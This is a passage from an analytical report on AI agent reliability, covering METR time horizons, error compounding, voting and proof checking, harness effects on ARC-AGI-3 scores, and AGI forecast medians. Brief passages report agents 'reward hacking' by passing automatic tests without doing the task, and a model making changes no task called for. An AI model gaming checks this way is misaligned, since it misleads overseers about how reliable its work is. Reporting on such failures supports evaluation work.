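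Much of what people have called unreliability in AI agents was therefore an error in the test. The remaining inconsistency is harder to attribute to test errors. A fixed answer key can't make an agent pass a task one day and fail it the next, although a live website can, and GAIA uses the live web. Even a benchmark without errors can't measure consistency on a task if the agent attempts it only once. The reliability study cites a 2025 paper by Vendrow and colleagues for the broader finding that popular benchmarks measure capability but not reliability.

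### Whether the gap is closing

The gap between what a system can do sometimes and what it does every time has a more direct measure than the study's overall score. Suppose an agent has just succeeded at a task. How likely is it to succeed again if someone repeats the task? The published figures are enough to work this out. With a success rate a, an outcome consistency C and K runs per task, the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed (pass^2) is

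pass^2 = a − (1 − C)/4 × K/(K − 1)

For GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks, pass^2 is 0.795 − 0.171/4 × 3/2, or about 0.73. The factor of 3/2 corrects for the small number of runs. Dividing pass^2 by the success rate, a = 0.795, gives a 92% chance of repeating a success.

| | Success rate | Chance of repeating a success |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline tasks** | | |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 87% |
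| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 92% |
| **GAIA** | | |
| Least accurate model | 12.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 80% |
| Most accurate model | 79.2% | 94% |

The GAIA figures assume five runs per task. With three, they would be lower by between one and eight percentage points.

By this measure, the gap on the airline tasks has narrowed a great deal. A success by Claude 3 Haiku predicted the result of the next attempt little better than a coin toss, while a success by GPT-5.5 predicts it fairly well. Outcome consistency shows only a small gain over the same period because much of Claude 3 Haiku's 0.76 score came from tasks it failed every time. The conclusion that reliability has barely improved is correct for consistency as the researchers define it, but customers care about consistent success, which has improved along with capability.

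Even so, a 92% chance of repeating a success means about one success in twelve would be followed by a failure on the next attempt, and 26 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 would fail to repeat one success in five. If errors were expensive, an employer would have to check both kinds of work.

Newer models aren't always more dependable, either. Toloka's *gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the same tasks, with the same tools and settings. GPT-5.6 succeeded less often, did worse on repeated attempts, and more often left behind changes that the task didn't call for. The result held when Toloka removed any one type of task, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

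Toloka sells data for training and testing AI, so it benefits when evaluations seem necessary. It also collected the two sets of results at different times, and can't rule out that the companies' servers changed in between. But a model that takes more initiative could well finish harder tasks and also do more things nobody asked for. A single release could then widen what a system can do while making it less dependable.

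## Whether errors accumulate in long tasks and can be repaired

An agent that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). This is compounding, and it makes small differences in reliability matter more as tasks get longer:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
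| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Those who favor breadth as the criterion still have a reason to care about reliability, because errors compound over long tasks. An agent that can do every step of a month-long project but gets one step in a hundred wrong will almost never deliver a sound project, so the project is outside its range of competence even though each step is within it.

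The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk and that any mistake makes the whole task fail. People notice and correct many of their mistakes. An AI agent might do the same, or someone might build a system around it that does.

### METR's time horizons

METR has the best-known data on how success falls as tasks get longer. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced its current suite of 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it, and each AI agent attempts every task about six to eight times.

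METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The formula, from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), is equivalent to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- t is the length of the task in human working time, and p(t) is the agent's predicted success rate at that length.
- h is the 50% horizon, since t = h gives a success rate of one half.
- β is the slope. The larger it is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer.

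If h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, the horizon at success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so an agent with a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, and an agent with a slope of 0.5 has one a sixteenth as long. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve as the 50% horizon and doesn't test it separately.

An agent with a four-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people four hours. It may need far less time itself, and METR (2026) warns against reading the horizon as the length of time an AI can work independently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that 1,000 one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new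 problem.

The horizon also mixes erratic behaviour with missing abilities. GPT-5's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, which suggests missing abilities, and had mixed results on the rest, which suggests erratic behaviour.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

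S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here T is the 50% horizon, which is also the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

An agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, determines its horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon about ten times shorter.

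An agent would produce this curve if it had to succeed at every subtask in a chain and its chance of failure per minute stayed constant. Ord therefore took the fit as indirect evidence that AI agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. His main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. He had not formally compared the model with METR's logistic curve, and he recommended that someone do so.

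Human success fell more slowly than the half-life model predicts. People in METR's data succeeded at about half of 90-minute tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at 6% of 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the graph combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant failure rate.

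### From 80% to 99%

Claude Opus 4.5, which METR tested in late 2025 on its older suite of 170 tasks, shows how much depends on the choice of curve. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's estimates of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The half-life model predicts 93 minutes at 80%, so it fits badly here. A logistic curve fits both figures if its slope is about 0.58. Extending the two curves to 99% gives very different answers:

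| | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| Logistic curve through both estimates | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | about 7 seconds |

An employer who needs 99% reliability could give Opus 4.5 short errands on one estimate and almost nothing on the other.

The half-life model's poor fit at 80% doesn't make the seven-second figure trustworthy. METR attributed the gap between the two horizons to the AI model's relative success on longer tasks. One participant in the discussion reported that it completed about half of the tasks between 4 and 16 hours but only a quarter of those between 2 and 4 hours. Most tasks in the shorter group were in cybersecurity, so the subject may have mattered more than the length. The groups are also small. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the older suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours.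 METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to over 20.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Showing a success rate above 99% at a single length, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 independent tasks without a failure. That is more than METR has across all lengths, from one second to over 20 hours. Faulty tasks would also matter more. If the automatic scorer wrongly rejected correct work on one task in 50, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced time horizons, already cautioned that success rates near 100% are difficult to measure.

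A few failures on very easy tasks can distort the whole logistic curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so an unexpected failure makes the fitted slope shallower. METR demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

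METR also tried a curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%, on the assumption that an agent sometimes fails even trivial tasks. Research on human reliability inspired the figure, since people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. If AI agents have such a ceiling, they have no 99.9% horizon, because they can't reach that reliability on even the shortest tasks.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that for 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, only five have measured times.

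Even if task lengths were measured exactly, tasks of the same length would differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for an AI as a task 4.7 times as long. An 80% horizon could therefore refer either to tasks of average difficulty for their length or to tasks picked at random. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates the first at 21 minutes and the second at under one minute. Employers who can't choose which tasks arrive need the second figure. But a statistician who works with METR replied that his own model, which also averages over random tasks, gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so reasonable methods can disagree widely even at 80%.

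Nguyen and Fithian found another reason to distrust the extrapolation. When they allowed the relationship between human completion time and difficulty to curve, tasks that take humans 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. If an agent does about equally well throughout that range, a small change in its success rate can move its 80% horizon from one end to the other. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within the range, so it is a poor basis for extrapolating to a 99% horizon.

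METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the 99% horizon would be 14 minutes on the half-life model and about 4 minutes on a logistic curve through the 50% and 80% horizons. If the 50% horizon were 30 hours, these results would be 26 minutes and 1 minute. METR can't say whether 16 or 30 hours is closer, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It also tested an early version of the model, which seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched, according to Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's note on modelling assumptions. In August 2026 METR's tracker had no later entry, and it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a horizon.

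### Whether the risk changes during a task

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant failure rate by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. The failure rate rises during the task if κ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9. He concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they progress, and that people improve more because they are better at correcting errors.

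Ord accepted this and withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he also noted that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well but differ at high reliability. The Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. For Opus 4.5, a Weibull curve through the same two estimates gives a 99% horizon of two or three seconds. Hamilton calculated that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

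But Hamilton's conclusion about error correction doesn't follow from the curve. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 10 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent will succeed at 50% of tasks that take 2.6 hours. A single constant failure rate would predict 25% at twice that length, but the agent succeeds at 36%, because most of its successes are on the easy tasks. The failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within every task and the agent never corrects a mistake. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the stronger result that no logistic or Weibull curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during each task.

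Zhao shows that repeated runs can help test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long with the same failure rate. In the example, the agent would succeed on both attempts at 36% of the 2.6-hour tasks, which matches its single-attempt success rate at 5.2 hours. If the failure rate rose during each task, the agent would be more likely to succeed on both attempts at the shorter task than on one attempt at the longer one.

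Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. For the five leading models on the older suite, the rate appeared to rise. The evidence from the newer suite is weaker, and when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a clear rise could mean either that mistakes build up during a task or that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. To separate these explanations, Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at different points and running each version repeatedly.

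*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the risk of failure accelerates in long runs. From an average reliability of 61% per step, it projects a 42% success rate over 8 steps and 24% over 100. But a single agent with that reliability would complete 8 steps only 2% of the time, so the projections presumably average very reliable cases with very unreliable ones. As in Zhao's argument, such an average is a poor guide to what happens in any one run.

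### Repair during the task

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its chance of finishing with no remaining errors rises to 90%, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and fixed none.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models carry out a long plan. The models received both the plan and the facts they needed, so failures couldn't be due to poor planning or missing knowledge. They became less accurate as the steps went on, partly because earlier mistakes in the text they were working from made them more likely to make new ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before each answer largely avoided it.

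The error rates come from 2025 models on a simple artificial task, so they are out of date, but the mechanism still matters for designing repairs. If old mistakes cause new ones, it helps to remove the old ones from the agent's working record, and an agent that starts each step from a clean summary may do better than one that keeps its whole history.

Sinha and colleagues also show that a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase the number of steps an agent can complete. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 693 steps, although a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

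### Voting

Another way to repair errors is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If three attempts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). Like a second attempt, voting helps agent A but not agent B, which fails the same questions every time.

Real agents fall in between. Suppose all three attempts fail together on 5% of questions and the remaining errors are independent. The majority is then right about 94% of the time, and extra votes cannot raise that above 95%. If an agent is usually wrong about a question, voting makes it wrong more often.

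The mathematician John von Neumann asked in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) whether a machine made of faulty parts could compute reliably. One of his methods was to run three copies of each part and take a majority vote after every stage. The devices that count the votes can also fail. If one fails with probability ε, and each of its three inputs is independently wrong with a small probability η, its output is wrong with a probability of about ε + 3η².

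If voters fail 1% of the time and their inputs are wrong 2% of the time, the result is wrong about 1.1% of the time. Voting after every stage therefore stops errors from building up, however long the computation runs, but von Neumann found that this works only if the voters fail less than one time in six. Voting also can't reduce the error rate below the voters' own failure rate. The same limit applies when a language model judges other models' answers, because its own mistakes carry over into the result.

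Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to get a language model through the Towers of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In earlier experiments, leading models almost always failed with more than five or six discs.

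Their system, MAKER, gives every move to a fresh model call that sees only what it needs for that move. It keeps asking for answers until one has k more votes than any other. It also throws away badly formatted answers, because a formatting error may be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong as well. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

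1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a model that gets 99% of moves right, the formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of a perfect game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes about four answers per move. If errors are independent, this fourfold increase in computing makes success nearly certain on a task that would otherwise almost certainly fail. MAKER completed all the moves without an error, and Meyerson and colleagues report that fairly small models without extended reasoning were good enough.

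A short computer program can solve the puzzle perfectly, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, but they chose it to test whether a language model can carry out a very long procedure. A more serious limitation is that they divided the task into steps themselves and left open how a system could discover those steps. The position of the discs contains everything a player needs to choose the next move, but a lawyer preparing a case has no set list of moves, and much of the job is working out what to do next. MAKER also counts two answers as agreeing only if they match exactly, which works for moving a disc but not for writing a paragraph.

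### Tasks with and without a cheap check

A check that recognises correct answers is more powerful than a vote, because it can pick out a correct answer even when most attempts fail. If a model finds a valid proof once in 100 attempts on average, and a program can verify proofs, 459 independent attempts give a 99% chance of finding at least one valid proof. With such a check, a high pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) becomes a high success rate for the whole system.

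Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every inference follows from the rules. The program rejects a proof with even one bad step in ten thousand, so errors can't accumulate unnoticed. Astra's part in OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes solution, helping to formalise and verify another model's proof, therefore mattered for reliability as well as for mathematics. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because a wrong definition can lead to a valid proof of a different theorem.

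A model that succeeds less often needs a more accurate checker. Suppose a checker accepts every valid proof but also 1% of invalid ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, only about one in 900 accepted proofs is wrong, but if it is right 1% of the time, about half are. Generating many candidates and keeping those that pass is therefore much safer with formal proof checking than with a very good but fallible reviewer.

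Automatic software tests cover only what someone thought to test. METR found that its agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. METR also has to look for "reward hacks", in which an agent passes the automatic test without doing the task as intended. If an agent can pass a test this way, its work may look more reliable than it is.

In many jobs, the work is hard to check. Someone who reviews a legal opinion or a diagnosis may need nearly as much skill and time as the person who produced it. It can take years to learn whether a business strategy or a hiring decision was right, and by then nobody can test the alternative. Some actions, such as deleting a database or sending money to the wrong account, are easy to check, but only once it is too late. An agent can rehearse such actions in a copy of the system or ask for approval first,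 but each approval uses some of the human time that the agent was meant to save.

Coding agents and theorem provers could therefore become dependable well before agents that give advice, even if the underlying model is equally good at both kinds of work. Anyone who defines AGI by reliability across a wide range of work can't infer that a system gives reliable advice from its reliability at coding and proofs.

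### Whether a harness's reliability belongs to the model

MAKER's reliability came largely from the software around the model, and anyone deciding whether a model is AGI has to decide whether to include that software in the assessment.

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for the Provider Adapter harness and 62.7% for the Standard harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets Astra carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

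| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort, and the run cost about $23,000 instead of $26,000. With the adapter, its scores varied by about three percentage points across the effort settings, compared with 45 on the Standard harness. The scores depend on how few moves the model needs as well as on whether it finishes, so they aren't plain success rates. The table also doesn't show how often Astra would repeat a result.

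The technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. That comparison was unfair, but the headline gives the harness too much credit. The adapter lets Astra keep what it has already worked out, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter contains rules or strategies for the games. A fairer test of the headline would run other companies' models with equally good memory features and see how much of the gap remains.

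ARC Prize treats the two scores as measuring different things and plans to publish both. It regards the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Standard harness is reasonable for ranking models, but solving the games with it is a strange requirement for general intelligence. The people who set the human baseline could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. If they had forgotten it after every move and had only brief notes, they would probably have done much worse too.

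A better criterion is how much of the work someone has to redo for each new task. MAKER relies on people to break the puzzle into steps, and it would need a new breakdown for a tax return or a clinical trial. Its reliability therefore belongs to a narrow system, like Deep Blue's skill at chess, even though the model inside can attempt many other things. A memory feature that works unchanged on any long task is more like part of the agent. By that standard, the 99.9% counts as Astra's, provided the same adapter also helps with work unrelated to games. ARC-AGI-3 can't establish that, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals.

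People also rely on outside help, such as a surgeon's checklist or a colleague who counts the instruments. If the surgeon keeps that help in a comparison, the model should keep its harness, and the effort of any human checking should count against both.

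## What each definition does to AGI forecasts

Forecasters usually give a median date for AGI, the date by which they think it is as likely as not to have arrived. The medians published in 2026 for human-level AI and nearby milestones range from 2028 to 2098. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress, but they are also forecasting different milestones.

### The questions and their medians

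Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). It requires "a single unified software system" (Metaculus, 2023) that can do four things a typical college-educated person would find easy: reliably pass a Turing test, score 90% on a test of common-sense reading, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to explore the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028.

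The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had a median forecast of October 2032 in July. Its first requirement, as quoted in a copy on the forecasting site Manifold, is to "reliably pass a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test" with text, images and audio. The system must also average 90% on exam questions from dozens of subjects, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and assemble a detailed model car from the instructions.

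The harder question requires different success rates in different tests. "Reliably" has no numerical threshold. The programming test excludes systems that need many attempts, but the car test requires only one successful demonstration, so a system could pass it even if it failed nine times out of ten.

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for the easier question moved ten months later, while the median for the harder one moved eight months earlier. These shifts more likely reflect how the questions resolve than forecasters becoming more pessimistic about the easy tests and more optimistic about the hard ones. A question resolves only when someone demonstrates a qualifying system or its developer credibly says that one exists. Companies have little reason to train a model on a game from 1984, so the median partly reflects when forecasters expect someone to run the tests.

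Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a much more demanding definition. AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

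The 2050 figure excludes the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it moves the median to the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The experts put 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, so the unconditional median is roughly 2057. A footnote in the same article describes AGI differently, as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This description requires greater skill across a narrower range of tasks, and some panelists may have had something like it in mind.

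The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast in the latest survey is 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before almost all the models in this report existed. AI Impacts also thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

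The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts a narrower milestone called the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group has since shortened its forecasts slightly, and these forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

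| Milestone | Range required | Success rate required | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | four tests | "reliably" on one, 90% on another | August 2028 |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | conversation, exams, programming, one robotic task | from a single success to 90% | October 2032 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | every mainly non-physical occupation, 90% of the tasks in each | none stated, but better than the 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 |
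| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | every task | none stated, but better than human workers | 2042 |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | software engineering at an AI company | whatever the company would accept | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |

None of the five definitions requires a 99% success rate. Two use human performance as the standard. The automated coder definition instead depends on whether an employer would rather keep all its engineers or all its AI, and the employer would keep the engineers if the AI's mistakes cost too much. This avoids an arbitrary percentage, but no company will ever have to make that choice, so outsiders will have to guess what it would have chosen.

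### "Most" and "every"

If a definition of AGI requires AI to master every occupation, AGI arrives only when AI masters the last one, however early it masters the rest. Suppose there are 400 occupations, and from 2027 onwards AI masters half of the remaining ones every three years. It will have mastered half of them by 2030, 90% by 2037 and the last one in about 2053. Definitions that require half, 90% or all of the occupations would therefore give dates up to 23 years apart, even among forecasters who agree about what AI will do and when.

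Uncertainty has a similar effect. If a forecaster is 99% sure that AI will master each of 100 occupations by 2040, and the chances are independent, the probability that it will have mastered all of them is only 37%. Small chances of failure at each step compound in the same way when an agent attempts a long task. The chances for different occupations are not fully independent, since a general advance in AI would help in many of them at once, so the true figure would be higher.

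The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is strict about occupations but lenient within each one. It would include an AI that couldn't do the hardest tenth of every job, but exclude one that did everything perfectly except air traffic control. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance of this by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is 16 years earlier than the experts' 2050. A definition that requires only most jobs would be expected to give an earlier date, but he might also be more optimistic than they are.

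Alexander distinguishes AI that could do these jobs from AI that does them, and gives only a 50% chance that AI would be doing half of all knowledge work within ten years of being able to do 90% of it. Slow adoption is one of Kapoor and Narayanan's reasons for denying that AGI is a milestone. It can also put two forecasts a decade apart when one forecaster dates AGI by what AI can do and the other by what it has changed.

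Isolating the effect of the criterion requires the same people's answers to different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Going from long software tasks to every non-physical occupation adds about 20 years to both groups' median forecasts. This is the best available estimate of the effect of breadth, although the questions also differ in other ways, such as the limit on cost.

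Kokotajlo sees a much smaller gap. Besides the automated coder, he forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One reader noted in August 2026 that his median for this was less than two and a half years away, or early 2029 at the latest. That is within a year of his April median for the automated coder. He expects AI that automates coding to speed up AI research, so the remaining tasks would follow quickly. His colleague Brendan Halstead allows for a much longer gap. Some of his simulations cap it at five or ten years, and others don't cap it. How much a broad definition delays the forecast date of AGI therefore depends partly on how the forecaster expects AI to progress.

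### Fifty-six years from a change of wording

Some participants in AI Impacts' survey answered a question about "full automation of labor" instead. AI Impacts defines this as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio reports a median of 2098, 56 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence.

The last-domain argument can't explain this gap, because both questions use "every" or "any". If anything, the forecast for occupations should be the earlier one. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the two groups' medians can't both be right.

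*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, discusses the same gap in the 2023 survey, where it was 69 years. The review describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, whereas AI Impacts' own definition requires AI to do every task better than human workers. The difference between "most" and "every" would explain the gap only under the review's description.

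The survey paper doesn't fully explain why the gap is so large, but suggests that the different definitions and ways of asking contribute to it. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs that seem hard to automate, such as surgery, while "every task" stays abstract. Two wordings with almost the same meaning produced medians half a century apart, so when two surveys with different definitions give medians 10 or 20 years apart, the difference may come largely from the wording rather than from respondents working through what each definition implies.

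### What a higher success rate costs in time

Time horizons make it possible to convert a reliability requirement into a delay. Suppose a model's 50% horizon has just reached four hours. How long will it be before a later model succeeds at four-hour tasks 80% of the time? If all horizons grow at the same rate, the answer is

delay = D × log₂(h₅₀ / hₚ)

- D is the doubling time, the number of months in which horizons double.
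- h₅₀ is the 50% horizon of today's model.
- hₚ is today's horizon at the required success rate p.

Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 289 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 10.7. The 80% horizon therefore has to double 3.4 times to reach the current 50% horizon. If it doubles every four months, roughly the pace of recent estimates, this will take about 14 months.

A 99% requirement needs an extrapolation, and the two curves from the discussion of long tasks give very different delays:

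| Success rate required | Half-life curve | Logistic curve fitted to Opus 4.5 (slope 0.58) | Logistic curve with a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 22 months | 13 months |
| 99% | 24 months | 45 months | 27 months |
| 99.9% | 38 months | 68 months | 40 months |

Beyond 99%, each extra nine of reliability takes about 13 months on the half-life curve and 23 months on the fitted logistic curve. Both results are consistent with Karpathy's claim that every nine takes about the same amount of work, but only because the calculation assumes that the curves keep their shape. With the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons fixed, reliability improves only because the whole curve moves towards longer tasks.

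If developers worked on rare failures, success rates would stay high on longer tasks and then fall more steeply. If the slope of the curve rose from 0.58 to 1 by the time the 99% horizon reached the required length, the wait would be 27 months instead of 45. A flatter curve would lengthen the wait. If success rates had a ceiling, like the 99.5% in one of METR's curves, the wait for 99.9% would be indefinite.

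The 80% figure can be roughly checked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the longest 80% horizon on 20 April 2026 as an hour and a half, so the 80% horizon took at most 14 months to reach the earlier 50% level. METR changed its tasks in between, but the lag is about the right size. No similar check is possible at 99%.

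The delay is proportional to the doubling time. If horizons doubled every seven months, requiring 80% reliability would delay AGI by 24 months, and requiring 99% would delay it by 43 months on the half-life curve or 79 months on the fitted logistic curve. A strict reliability criterion therefore adds more years to a forecast that assumes slow progress than to one that assumes fast progress.

Some forecasters expect an even wider gap between what AI does half the time and what it does dependably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, 50% horizons will be years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, while 90% horizons on the same tasks will be more like hours or days. If the two horizons were two working years (4,000 hours) and one working day (8 hours), the ratio would be 500, and the 90% horizon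 would take about 36 months to reach two working years. But a low success rate matters less on these tasks because failures are easy to detect and reject.

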